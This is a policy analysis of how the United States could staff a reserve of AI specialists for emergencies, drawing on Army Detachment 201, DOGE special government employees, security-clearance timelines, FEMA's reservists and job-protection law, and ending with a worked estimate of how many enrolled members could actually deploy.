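Representative Zach Nunn's discussion draft, *To establish a National Defense Executive Reserve, and for other purposes* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would rebuild the reserve and require units at the Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security departments. OPM would write rules on the units' size, pay, clearances and exercises, and on the permanent staff who run them. Members would have the same job protection as the Federal Emergency Management Agency's intermittent staff. The draft also aims to set up conflict-of-interest controls before the reserve is activated, which Eisenhower's order did not do.

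The draft would require the president to develop a voluntary agreement with industry on a current defence problem, such as restoring critical infrastructure after a catastrophic cyberattack, and to use at least one unit of the reserve in doing so. This would give the reserve some work in years without an emergency, and similar planning would suit AI specialists too. However, only the president could activate the reserve, and only during a declared national emergency. Michigan dropped a similar condition for its cyber volunteers in 2017.

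### Detachment 201

On 13 June 2025, the U.S. Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. The Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) names them as Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. The unit is named after status code 201, which a web server returns when it has created something new.

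The Army said the four would work on targeted projects as "senior advisors." Defense One's *The Army’s not sure what its new ‘Executive Innovation Corps’ will actually* (2025) noted that it had not said which projects. Members must serve at least 112 hours a year and can work remotely, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. That is 14 eight-hour days, compared with about 38 days for a traditional reservist.

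The rank of lieutenant colonel attracted criticism because career officers usually need more than a decade to reach it. Inside the Pentagon, though, lieutenant colonels are fairly junior and often hold the lowest rank in the room. The Army could have made the executives full colonels only with Senate confirmation. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), the source of these details, put the pay at roughly $10,000 a year. The pay was unlikely to have attracted Sankar, who had sold $367.9 million of Palantir shares the year before and promised to give his Army pay to charity.

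Accounts of the training differ. Military.com reported a two-week course, partly online and partly at Fort Benning in Georgia. Defense One expected the officers to take a fitness test and a course for directly commissioned officers, but Army Technology later reported that the Army would require neither the test nor the usual six-week course. Fitness matters little for remote advice, but outsiders do need an induction to learn who makes decisions and how to handle sensitive information.

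### Recusal at Detachment 201

Military.com reported in June 2025 that the four officers would not withdraw from their companies' business with the Defense Department. Steve Warren, then an Army spokesman, said that they would not make purchasing decisions and that the Army had no interest in favouring any company. The nearly two dozen defence officials, analysts and congressional aides who spoke to the outlet strongly supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but nearly all criticised how the Army had introduced the unit. Several officials warned that rivals might see favouritism in any later contract with the officers' companies.

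The Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, took the complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general on 1 July. In a letter reported by MeriTalk, it argued that the officers could use their positions or non-public information to benefit their employers, and noted that Palantir and its subsidiaries alone had received over $1 billion in Pentagon contracts. A year later, The Next Web mentioned the request but reported no finding from the inspector general.

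Military.com reported objections from anonymous congressional aides. One national security adviser worried that it was unclear what wealthy executives would gain from serving. In July 2026, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a similar complaint about a separate Pentagon plan to hire people from finance, technology and defence companies into a new contracting office for up to $438,000 a year. Those recruits would work on contracts, which the Army bars Detachment 201 from doing.

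The Army later described stricter rules. Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, a spokesman, told DefenseScoop (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026) that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. They file a confidential financial disclosure and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each task before members start it. The law also bars members from choosing suppliers.

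The new statement may be consistent with the original report, because the Army's rule covers what Sankar does as an officer, while the report seems to concern what the executives do for their companies. Sankar could therefore stay out of every Army decision about Palantir and still help Palantir sell to the Army. The rule also cannot stop an officer from learning about the Army's concerns and what it may want to buy. Using confidential information for private gain is illegal, but outsiders would struggle to detect it, because the disclosures are confidential and the Army has published few details of the work.

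The timing of some contracts looked bad. Meta announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril just before Bosworth joined, and OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the swearing-in. But companies don't negotiate contracts of that size in a few days, so the officers' Army service is very unlikely to have produced it. Palantir was also a large Pentagon supplier long before Sankar joined the Army. The companies' gains show that the officers had a strong interest in Pentagon spending, but not that anyone misused a position. The unit's reputation has been harmed, while self-dealing and leaks of useful information to employers are only suspected.

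Recusal also limits how a reserve can use its members' expertise. Sankar was the technical head of one of the Army's main software suppliers when the Army recruited him. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told DefenseScoop that Sankar could not deal with AI programmes as a reservist but had been very helpful on managing talent. An AI reserve that applied the same rule during an incident could not use the knowledge for which it had recruited its members.

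### What the Army got from it

The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits the first four officers with influencing work on munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own factories, autonomous systems and defences against drones. Miller said that they had helped the Army place software developers with operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division, identified supply chains that slow the manufacture of munitions, and helped adapt self-driving technology from cars to aircraft and boats.

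All of these claims come from the Army, which gave DefenseScoop no further details when asked. Outsiders cannot tell whether the developers would have reached the units anyway. Four experienced executives plausibly gave useful advice, but there is no published evidence of how much difference it made.

The Army expanded the unit on 10 June 2026, when it commissioned Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet security company Cloudflare; Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures; and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research laboratory. It had also cut the time needed to bring in directly commissioned specialists from more than 18 months to about six. The Navy plans something similar, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*. In November, *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (Harper,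 2026) reported that the Navy wanted to use direct commissions to bring sought-after technology experts into its Reserve.

Miller described the officers as "deployable assets", and being deployable is an advantage over unpaid volunteers who can refuse a call. But nothing in the Army's account suggests that the detachment has responded to an emergency, and its recruits are mostly executives. Someone who directs hundreds of researchers may advise a general well but not be the right person to search a model for a backdoor. A reserve for AI incidents would need more of the people who report to such executives.

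### DOGE's special government employees

Elon Musk was the best-known special government employee of 2025. He led DOGE's work while running Tesla and SpaceX, and left at the end of May, about 130 days after the president's inauguration. Tom Krause, who worked on the Treasury's payment systems, was also a special government employee while remaining chief executive of Cloud Software Group. Other DOGE staff held different kinds of appointment, so DOGE is only a partial test of that status.

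The public learned little about the finances of Musk, the most powerful member. The White House said that he would file a confidential disclosure and withdraw from any matter that raised a conflict of interest, which left much of the judgement to Musk himself. Detachment 201's rule is stricter, at least on paper, because Army lawyers check each task first.

Concern about special government employee status predates DOGE. Common Dreams described an earlier dispute over these employees at a Pentagon investment office, and a bill that would have applied all federal ethics laws to them. The bill would also have barred them from matters that might benefit themselves or an employer or client from the previous four years.

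Most of the suspicion about money concerned Musk's companies. Democratic staff on the Senate's investigations subcommittee estimated in April 2025 that Musk and his companies had faced at least $2.37 billion in potential federal liability when the administration took office. The staff were estimating what Musk could gain if agencies dropped their cases, and did not show that he had made agencies drop them. Members of Congress also asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate how the Pentagon was awarding contracts for the Golden Dome missile shield, including any involvement by Musk, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. SpaceX was reportedly a frontrunner for the work. The request is evidence that the members were seriously concerned, but does not show that any contract was rigged.

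### What the courts found

The court cases over DOGE mostly concerned power and access to data. In February 2025, Judge Jeannette Vargas barred DOGE staff from the Treasury's payment systems after finding that the Treasury had brought them in hastily. Officials had mistakenly given one of them permission to edit a database as well as read it, though the Treasury found no sign that this person had changed anything. Vargas later allowed staff in once they had completed the required training.

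In March, Judge Theodore Chuang ruled that Musk had probably exceeded the authority of an adviser by helping to close the US Agency for International Development. An appeals court suspended the order ten days later. Musk's status let him start work without Senate confirmation, but the case left it unclear how much power a person appointed that way could use.

The clearest evidence of misconduct comes from the Social Security Administration. In June 2025, the Supreme Court let DOGE staff there use personal records while a lawsuit continued. In January 2026, the Justice Department admitted in that lawsuit that members of the team had shared data through an outside server the agency had not approved. The agency could not establish exactly what data the team had put on the server. One member had also signed an agreement with a political advocacy group that wanted to examine voter rolls.

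None of these rulings found that a DOGE member had enriched a private employer. The documented failures were in training, supervision and control of data, and a reserve could make the same mistakes even if its members owned no shares. The risk is greater in an AI incident because investigators may need a model's weights, and a stolen copy would be valuable to a rival company or a foreign government.

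DOGE made cuts quickly. Its website claimed savings of about $175 billion around the time Musk left, but the figure is unreliable. An early version of the site's list of savings had valued an $8 million contract at $8 billion. DOGE did show that the government can put outsiders to work within days when the White House insists, although at the Treasury they started before the department had finished preparing them.

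## Appointing and security-clearing experts before a crisis

An AI specialist who offers to help a US agency in an emergency usually cannot start that day, even unpaid. Federal law generally forbids agencies to accept free labour. O'Brien and colleagues note an exception for emergencies that threaten life or property, which might cover a failing power grid. But a volunteer would still need a pass, a computer account and permission to see sensitive material. The agency normally has to appoint the person to a post, check for financial ties and, for much national security work, obtain a security clearance, the government's decision that a person may see classified information. A researcher who has never done government work has no clearance for the agency to look up, as a hospital would look up a volunteer's medical licence.

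### Three ways to appoint an outsider

O'Brien and colleagues found three powers in federal hiring law that suit a reserve. Each lets an agency skip the usual competition and employ people intermittently, meaning only when called. Special government employee status does not replace these powers, because an agency can give it only to someone it appoints by another route.

| Route | Who can serve | Limits on the work | Pay |
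|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | May lead projects but not supervise federal staff | The agency and the lender agree who pays |
| Expert or consultant appointment | People from any employer, or none | May not do the work of regular staff or cover staff shortages | Up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or none |
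| Schedule A appointment | Usually people from any employer; one version takes only university faculty | Vary by version | Ordinary federal scale |

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an institution lends an employee to an agency, and the agency might pay nothing. The lender cannot be a for-profit company, so the Act excludes staff from most frontier AI companies, including Anthropic. It also excludes independent researchers, who have no institution to lend them. Staff from METR or Redwood Research could probably serve this way.

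An agency must certify each new lender as a non-profit, and can do so only when it has a particular person to bring in. The certification is permanent and can apply across the government, so borrowing one person from each useful institute in a quiet year would remove this step for the institute's other staff. The lender could still end an assignment at any time, and might need its experts most during a crisis.

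Company staff can take expert and consultant appointments, and those who waive federal pay can keep drawing their company salaries. An intermittent appointment can continue indefinitely. However, appointees cannot do regular employees' work. An agency with its own AI security team could make the best use of an outside expert, but it is also the most likely to be affected by this restriction. Its officials would have to define a separate job, such as examining a model's internal computations when the permanent team only tests the model's outputs.

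Schedule A is a set of job categories that OPM has exempted from the usual examinations. One category, for a "critical hiring need", allows a 30-day appointment with one 30-day extension. Appointees can do work that regular staff also do, and O'Brien and colleagues think an agency could conceivably use the category within days or a couple of weeks. However, the appointment is too short to keep someone on standby for a year, so this category suits people whom an agency finds during the crisis.

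A different Schedule A category, for intermittent scientific and technical experts, fits a standing roster better because its members can stay on indefinitely if they work less than half the year. OPM can also create new categories without asking Congress. Since the president put OPM in charge of the AI reserve, it could create one for reservists.

The usual hiring time of three to six months is best supported for assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce, found that these assignments take that long on average from the first paperwork to the first day, and sometimes a year. It thought Schedule A hiring probably took about as long. O'Brien and colleagues give no separate average for expert appointments. The range is a reasonable guide to ordinary hiring, but it is little help in estimating how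 fast a determined agency could move in an emergency.

### How long a clearance takes

An applicant for a clearance needs a sponsor, which can be an agency or a company with classified government work. The applicant then fills in a questionnaire and gives fingerprints. Investigators check records and may interview relatives, friends, neighbours and colleagues. Officials called adjudicators then decide whether the person is an acceptable risk. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes 85 per cent of national security clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

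The two main clearance levels are Secret and Top Secret. Some work also requires a further approval for access to "sensitive compartmented information", which the government controls more tightly.

The official figures below come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of government vetting. The contractor figures are also DCSA's, as reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances.

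| Measure | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process, fastest 90 per cent of cases across government, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Official target for the whole process | 40 days | 75 days |
| Whole process, average of all contractor cases, 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |
| Preliminary permission to start work, April to June 2026 | 11 days | 24 days |

The official figure of 148 days excludes the slowest tenth of cases. AI researchers could easily fall into that tenth, because adjudicators consider foreign contacts and the field is very international. The contractor figures include every case, which explains part of the gap, but contractors also waited longer when DCSA used the older measure. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) reports that the fastest 90 per cent of contractors' Top Secret cases took 227 days in the last three months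 of 2025, compared with 205 days across government. Hiring experts through a contractor is therefore unlikely to shorten the wait for a clearance.

Clearing a contractor takes an average of 243 days: 20 for paperwork, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the adjudication that follows. O'Brien and colleagues recommend paying for more investigators, but on these figures more adjudicators would help at least as much. An automated service can already decide simple cases, and 39 of a targeted 68 agencies were using it by June.

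DCSA is also trying to speed up its checks with AI. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who described AI making "little tiny decisions" and passing them to a human. The "hours" can apply to only part of the work, since the average investigation in the Top Secret tier still took 82 days between April and June. The number of pending cases was also rising again.

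These times are approximate. GAO found that most of the clearance data it reviewed, from the spring of 2024, was unreliable. It also found that the official statistics leave out some of the time before an investigation begins, so applicants may wait longer than the reported times.

Roughly 80 per cent of people start work on a preliminary determination, before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data. The preliminary determination is based on a few quick checks and does not by itself allow a person to read classified material. An agency can grant an interim clearance for that while the investigation continues. Experts told O'Brien and colleagues that interim clearances save several months, but that some agencies restrict the holders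 so heavily that they can do little useful work.

### Keeping a clearance usable

A reservist might go years between call-ups, and the clearance has to be maintained during that time. Until recently, clearance holders went through a new investigation every few years. Automated record checks, called continuous vetting, have largely replaced these investigations, and DCSA stopped offering them at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Continuous vetting suits a reserve because most members would have nothing to do unless a check raised an alert.

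When an alert appears, someone has to reach the person and resolve it. ClearanceJobs reported that DCSA has acknowledged this is difficult with people who have changed employers or left trusted positions. An open alert can also stop someone from moving to a new programme, even if the cause turns out to be trivial. Alerts awaiting investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June. A reserve office would need to keep members' contact details current and resolve alerts as they arose, or it might not learn of a problem until the day it called them up.

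A clearance can also lapse if its holder doesn't use it. A contractor's employee who has had no access to classified information for more than 24 months needs a new clearance, though a recent favourable decision may speed up the process. The twice-yearly exercises in O'Brien and colleagues' plan could prevent a similar lapse among reservists if some of the exercises used classified material.

Getting agencies to accept one another's clearances may be the biggest obstacle for a reserve that lends people across government. Agencies are supposed to do this under a principle called reciprocity. Within the Defense Department, DCSA takes up to two days to approve a transfer. O'Brien and colleagues found that transfers between agencies can take weeks or months, even for someone whose clearance is higher than the new job requires. GAO has found the reciprocity data too unreliable for proper oversight,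 so there is no dependable average for how long these transfers take.

### Two timelines

Two American engineers at a frontier AI company, both needed for Top Secret work, illustrate the difference enrolment makes. One joined a reserve a year ago, while the agency first phones the other on day 0.

| Step | Enrolled beforehand | First contacted on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Already done | Day 14, as a critical hiring need |
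| Permission to start work | Already done | Day 24 |
| Pass, laptop and accounts | Already done | About day 45 |
| Top Secret clearance | Agency accepts it by day 2 | Day 148 |
| Start of Top Secret work | Day 3 | Day 148, or sooner with an interim clearance |

The newcomer's dates are optimistic. They hold only if the agency starts the appointment and the vetting on the same day and issues equipment within three weeks of giving permission to start. At the ordinary pace of hiring, the appointment alone would take until between day 90 and day 180. Even on the fast schedule, the newcomer would miss the first six weeks. An eight-week investigation, like METR's at Anthropic, would have 11 days left when the newcomer started.

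The day 2 start for Top Secret work applies to a transfer inside the Defense Department. If the reservist went to the Energy Department and it took a month to accept the clearance, that work would start in the fifth week. A reserve should therefore arrange for the agencies most likely to need its members to accept their clearances before any call-up.

A Top Secret clearance case that took 148 days would run from 5 December 2026 to 2 May 2027. A reserve that begins recruiting this winter will therefore have few newly cleared members before the spring.

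### Citizenship and drug use

Only US citizens can hold a clearance, which excludes a large part of the AI field. Non-citizens earned 59 per cent of the AI-related doctorates that American institutions awarded in 2022, according to a White House report that O'Brien and colleagues cite. The share of today's AI specialists who are ineligible could differ, because some of those graduates have since become citizens or left the country, and some leading researchers have no doctorate.

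The citizenship requirements have some exceptions. One Schedule A category lets agencies hire a non-citizen when no qualified citizen is available, and a "limited access authorization" can give a non-citizen access to specific classified material. An agency might therefore be able to appoint a Canadian researcher but not grant them a clearance.

Britain puts more weight on residence. Its Security Check, the usual clearance for regular access to secret material, normally requires about five years of living in the UK. Foreign nationals can hold it, although some posts are open only to British citizens. Many foreign students who finish a doctorate in the United States would come close to meeting a similar residence requirement there.

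Past drug use is another barrier. Most American states have legalised marijuana in at least some circumstances, but clearance standards remain strict and agencies apply them differently. Experts told O'Brien and colleagues that some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others disregard use from several years ago. Some people probably never apply because they expect a refusal, especially in places such as Silicon Valley where drug use is more common, but nobody has counted how many.

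There are good reasons to keep strict rules. A reservist might handle a frontier model's weights, and someone with close family in a hostile country is easier to threaten. Hidden drug use exposes a person to blackmail, and someone who keeps breaking federal drug law may also break rules about secrets. Exceptions are also most tempting in an emergency, when officials have the least time to judge them. Haste can weaken controls, as it did when the Treasury admitted DOGE staff in 2025.

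The rules can exclude people whom the government badly needs and who pose little risk. O'Brien and colleagues suggest granting such people more waivers or shortening the period over which past drug use counts. The shorter period seems the better reform because people could check a published period before they apply. Agencies already grant waivers case by case, which adds time and leaves applicants guessing. One agency may also accept a history that another considers disqualifying, which weakens the security argument for the rules.

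The citizenship requirement is harder to waive, because the risk depends on the person's country and relatives as well as their conduct. A reserve would do better to offer most non-citizens work that requires no clearance.

### What a reserve could settle in advance

A reserve could clear every member before a crisis. A first Top Secret clearance costs the sponsoring agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 300 people would cost at least $1.5 million. The Congressional Budget Office expected three or four full-year posts in the cyber reserve to cost about the same. O'Brien and colleagues favour wide clearance because nobody can predict which secrets a crisis will involve. The cost is reasonable, but requiring clearance for every member would exclude non-citizens and people unwilling to go through the process.

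It would be better to clear only a core group and give the other members unclassified work. Much of the work in the 2026 incidents could have been divided this way. The three outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents needed the company's permission to read its records, which were commercial secrets, not government ones. In the power grid scenario, cleared members could study the intelligence about the foreign adversary while others tested the model for a backdoor. The two groups would sometimes need to share findings, so the core group should include people who can explain what to look for without revealing why.

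Members without a clearance would still need appointments. An agency could complete the paperwork in advance and keep each person on "zero-hour" status until called. Company staff could receive an intermittent expert appointment or one under the matching Schedule A category. Non-profit staff could serve under a signed Intergovernmental Personnel Act agreement, which lasts two years and can be extended once for up to two more. The agency could also issue passes and set up accounts in advance, which would save about three weeks in the timeline above.

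Some vetting may happen independently of the reserve. In section 4(c) of its June memorandum, the White House told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' most advanced AI. It listed help with vetting staff as one possible activity. Employees who pass these checks would be good candidates for the reserve. The memorandum does not make the checks count towards a clearance, but the government could save time by reusing the results.

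Allied governments could supply experts whom the American system cannot clear. A British researcher at a company in California faces the same citizenship rule as any other foreigner, but an allied government can vet its own experts and have them work under its authority. In a crisis, staff at the UK AI Security Institute, who already test Claude models, could examine a model in London and send the results to Washington without needing American appointments. The two governments would have to agree on what they could share, and the developer would have to provide access to the model.

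## Training, call-up and the number who can serve

Specialists who have an appointment and a clearance can start work in a crisis, but they still have to answer the call, get away from their regular jobs and know what to do when they arrive. Some of the best figures on how often people manage this come from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which keeps thousands of reservists on call for hurricanes, fires and floods. Although disaster relief has little in common with examining an AI model, FEMA's figures are useful because the agency calls people up every year, while Estonia rarely activates its cyber reserve.

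### Who makes the call, and who can refuse

| Reserve | Who calls members up | When | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA reservists | FEMA | A disaster needs more staff than the region has | Reply within 24 hours; three refusals in a year can end the appointment |
| National Disaster Medical System | Health secretary | A public health emergency or special event | Members commit to being available |
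| CISA cyber reserve, as the Senate passed it | CISA's director | A "significant incident" | Penalties left for CISA to study |
| Cyber Defence Unit, Estonia | Commander of the Defence League | A public authority asks for help | Members may decline for a good reason |
| Cyber Civilian Corps, Michigan | State technology department | An organisation asks for help | Members are volunteers |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | ENISA | A country or EU body asks for help | Depends on the company's contract |
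| AI National Security Strategic Reserve | Not decided | "As needed" | Not decided |

An AI reserve probably needs two call-up procedures. The office that runs it could send two or three people whenever an agency asks, much as Michigan does. A senior official would have to approve a call-up that takes dozens of engineers away from their companies. Neither procedure should require a declared national emergency.

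FEMA leaves choosing people largely to software. According to GAO's *FEMA Disaster Workforce*, a manager in the field requests a job title and skill level, and the system contacts matching staff, starting with those who have waited longest since their last deployment. If someone declines, it tries the next person. Managers can ask for an individual by name only with a detailed justification. This shares work fairly among people who can replace one another. But in an AI incident, only a few members may know the type of model at fault, so requests by name should be routine.

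If members have a day to answer a call-up, that is fast enough for an investigation that will last weeks, but too slow when a power grid is failing. A reserve could ask a few members each week to be ready within hours, and pay them for it.

Many people decline to deploy even after telling FEMA that they are available. GAO found that FEMA's permanent staff and reservists together turned down between 18 and 48 per cent of requests across eight major disasters in 2017 and 2018, and at least 38 per cent in six of them. The rate was highest for Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico, where conditions were harsh and many responders were already tired from two earlier hurricanes. Officials added that permanent staff had their regular work to do, and that reservists had no legal protection for their other jobs.

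Long service also drives people away. FEMA officials blamed part of their staff shortage on changes in 2012, when the agency required reservists to deploy for more days and gave many of them more junior posts. Many experienced people left. O'Brien and colleagues' plan for days or weeks of service therefore looks sensible.

### Keeping the old job

The Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act of 1994 (USERRA) protects the civilian jobs of military reservists in the United States. Someone who leaves a job to serve can return to it afterwards with the pay and seniority they would have had without the absence, and the employer may not punish them for going. Under the U.S. Code's *Reemployment rights of persons who serve in the uniformed services*, the employee normally has to give notice, and absences from one employer may not total more than five years, with some exceptions.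 The employee must also return on time, which usually means the first full working day after service of up to 30 days.

The Act does not require employers to make up lost pay. ASPR's *USERRA Frequently Asked Questions*, which advises employers of disaster medical team members, leaves that decision to them, though some states have passed laws on it. Special government employees can keep their company salaries, so an AI reservist's pay would depend mainly on how much the employer chose to keep paying. The Act's definition of job benefits includes employee stock ownership plans, but that alone does not settle what happens to shares that an employee earns gradually by staying at the company.

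Congress has extended USERRA to civilians one group at a time. It added urban search-and-rescue teams in 2016 and FEMA reservists in 2022, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *38 U.S.C. § 4303*. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs made the case for the FEMA change in its report *Civilian Reservist Emergency Workforce Act of 2021* (2021). FEMA paid its reservists only when they deployed but expected them to be available for most of the year, so few could also hold a full-time job. The committee said the reservist force had consistently fallen well short of its target because reservists lacked USERRA's protection.

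Extending the protection costs the government little. The Congressional Budget Office expected covering about 12,400 FEMA reservists to lead to roughly five extra complaints a year and cost under $500,000 over five years. At that rate, a 400-person AI reserve would lead to about one complaint every six years.

Special government employee status does not bring anyone under USERRA, so AI reservists would have to be covered another way. Congress could add them to the categories of people the law covers. The president can also designate "any other category of persons" in time of war or national emergency. The wording does not require the reservists to be responding to that emergency, so a president might try to rely on one declared for another reason, but an employer could dispute that.

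The rule for the disaster medical teams would be a better model for an AI law than the *Civilian Reservist Emergency Workforce Act of 2021*, which Congress passed in 2022. The act protects FEMA reservists while they train and while they serve in disasters and emergencies that the president has declared, so an AI law with the same wording would leave members unprotected in an ordinary incident with no such declaration. The rule for the medical teams applies whenever the health secretary activates them. The FEMA act does have one provision worth copying, which lets the agency's head decide that there was no time to give an employer notice and bars courts from reviewing that decision.

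Members also need protection from lawsuits, since an engineer who shuts down the wrong system could cause losses that no individual could pay. ASPR's *Commitments & Legal Protection* explains how this already works for disaster medical staff. If someone sues one of them over official work, the United States becomes the defendant instead once the Justice Department certifies that the staff member was acting within the scope of the job. AI reservists should have the same protection if the government appoints them as employees. Contractors' protection would depend on their contracts.

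### Taking orders and going home

Before FEMA's reservists arrive at a disaster, a small advance team sets up a field office, and a Federal Coordinating Officer takes charge of the whole federal response and decides how many people it needs. As the work declines, field leaders release staff from the groups they no longer need.

An AI reservist could easily end up with three bosses: the agency that appointed them, the task force handling the incident and the company still paying their salary. The call-up order should name one supervisor. It should also set an end date and the conditions for extending it, because an employer is more likely to release someone for two weeks than for an unknown period.

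Reservists also need time at the end of a deployment to return equipment, give up their access and write down what they tried, including what failed, so that the permanent staff can continue. If AI reservists had USERRA's short deadline for returning to work, this handover would have to count as part of their service. Otherwise they would have to do it in the evenings or leave it undone.

### What reservists would practise

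FEMA's experience is a reason not to rely on certificates. Its staff qualify for a post by completing courses and a list of practical tasks signed off by a coach, and they can generally expect to finish within four years. Yet in all 14 of GAO's relevant focus groups, participants said that some colleagues listed as qualified could not do their jobs effectively. Managers at one field office had 20 such people who could not perform basic tasks, such as logging in to the programme's information system. These are opinions rather than test results, but they were consistent across the groups.

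In 2024, FEMA deployed a record 13,500 employees after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, and some of them were not fully trained for the work, according to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026).

Members of an AI reserve would already know how to study models, so their training should cover the parts of an incident that they don't meet in their ordinary jobs. The first of these is getting access, which the outside investigators at OpenAI struggled to do. Reservists could practise asking a company, within the first hours, to preserve a working copy of the model along with its logs, written reasoning and settings. If the company's lawyers and engineers joined the drill, everyone would learn who could approve such a request before a real incident.

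Handling evidence is a related skill. Investigators often rerun a model from some point in an incident, as Anthropic did, and each rerun creates records that look much like the originals. Reservists should learn to copy the originals before touching anything, keep their own tests separate and log every step, because a court or regulator may later need to know which records came from the incident itself.

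Briefing officials may be the hardest part for researchers, who are used to waiting until they are sure. A useful drill would have reservists take a few minutes to explain what they think happened, how confident they are and what finding would change their minds.

Estonia's 2025 grid exercise was good practice for working under command, but a single exercise cannot show whether prior training helps, because everyone takes part in the same event. An agency could test this by giving the same sabotaged model to two teams of similar skill, only one of which had done the drills. It could then compare how long each team took to get the right logs and find the fault, and how accurate their briefings were. At the two exercises a year that O'Brien and colleagues suggest, the agency would need a few years of results to draw useful conclusions. Without such comparisons, though, it would be in the same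 position as FEMA, which, GAO found, had no way to assess how well its deployments had worked during the 2017 and 2018 disasters.

### When the employer needs the same people

Sending experts to an emergency can delay their regular work. The Environmental Protection Agency has between 210 and 260 coordinators who respond to disasters, and GAO reported that deploying them created backlogs in their main work on oil and chemical spills.

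The National Guard has the same problem with members who work as nurses or police officers. When a governor calls up a nurse in a pandemic, a hospital loses that nurse, so the call-up helps only if the nurse moves to a busier place or to more urgent work. The same is true of a police officer called up during a riot in the town where the officer works.

AI specialists work for far fewer employers than nurses do. When a company's model fails, its engineers are probably working on the problem already, so calling them up would add less to the response than calling up engineers from unaffected companies. Yet that company could be the most willing to lend staff. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, joining the government's response could limit the damage to its reputation. Its rivals have less to gain and may worry about exposing their own secrets.

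A cap on members from any one employer would limit how many people the reserve could lose when that employer has an incident. If 120 members of a 400-person reserve worked for one company, an incident there could remove 30 per cent of the roster at once. A cap of 40 members would reduce that to 10 per cent. A second cap could limit how many people the reserve calls from one team at a time. Strict caps would, however, exclude some of the best people, who are concentrated in a few companies.

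Release agreements could settle the rest in advance. Each would name the people a company is prepared to lend, how quickly it must release them and for how long. The difficult clause would be the exception that lets a company keep its staff. Employers will want it to cover any unforeseen crisis, as Kaska and colleagues expected in Estonia, so the government should try to limit it to incidents that affect the company's own systems. USERRA coverage would strengthen the government's position, because employees who wanted to serve could go without the company's consent. But using that right against an employer's wishes would be uncomfortable, and companies might respond by discouraging staff from enrolling.

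Compensating employers is affordable. Salvador and colleagues give a figure of $500,000 a year for a median software engineer in the AI industry. At that rate, borrowing ten engineers for two weeks would cost about $190,000. Compensation may persuade a university or a small non-profit to release staff, but it would matter little to a frontier AI company, which cannot hire a replacement for two weeks at any price.

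### From 400 names to 34 people

The following calculation is an illustration with invented percentages. It shows how a large roster can produce a small team.

| Condition | Share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | | 400 |
| Hold a current clearance | 60% | 240 |
| Free of conflicts of interest | 70% | 168 |
| Released by their employer | 50% | 84 |
| Have the skill this incident needs | 40% | 34 |

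The deployable share is about 8 per cent, although no single condition excludes more than 60 per cent of the members. If an investigation took eight weeks and each person could serve for two, the 34 deployable members would provide a team of eight or nine throughout.

Multiplying the four percentages is correct only if the conditions are independent, meaning that someone who meets one is no more or less likely to meet the others. Without that assumption, the same percentages are compatible with any number from 0 to 160. The maximum of 160 would require every skilled member to meet the other three conditions as well. The minimum would occur if every skilled member failed at least one of them. The general formula uses a different share at each step:

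deployable members = enrolled × share with the skill × share of those who are free of conflicts × share of those who are cleared × share of those whom employers release

In an AI reserve the conditions are unlikely to be independent, because the people who know the newest models best tend to work for, and own shares in, the companies that build them. Suppose that only 40 per cent of the 160 skilled members are free of conflicts, while 90 per cent of the other 240 are. The figure for the whole roster is still 70 per cent, but the number who can serve falls from 34 to 19. The table adds two more plausible differences, one after another, while keeping the averages for the whole roster the same.

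| Assumption about the 160 skilled members | Can serve | Roster needed for a team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Same as everyone else | 34 | About 120 |
| 40% free of conflicts, instead of 70% | 19 | About 210 |
| Also, 30% released, instead of 50% | 12 | About 350 |
| Also, 40% cleared, instead of 60% | 8 | About 520 |

The conditions can also overlap helpfully, as they do for a national laboratory specialist who has a clearance and owns no shares in an AI company. A roster with more of these people could supply a bigger team than one of the same size drawn mostly from companies. An office that recorded which of the four conditions each member met could count the people who met all four instead of multiplying averages.

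The government can change some of these shares more easily than others. In the first calculation, clearing every member would raise the result from 34 to 56. Persuading employers to release 80 per cent instead of 50 would raise it to about 54, but that depends on the companies.

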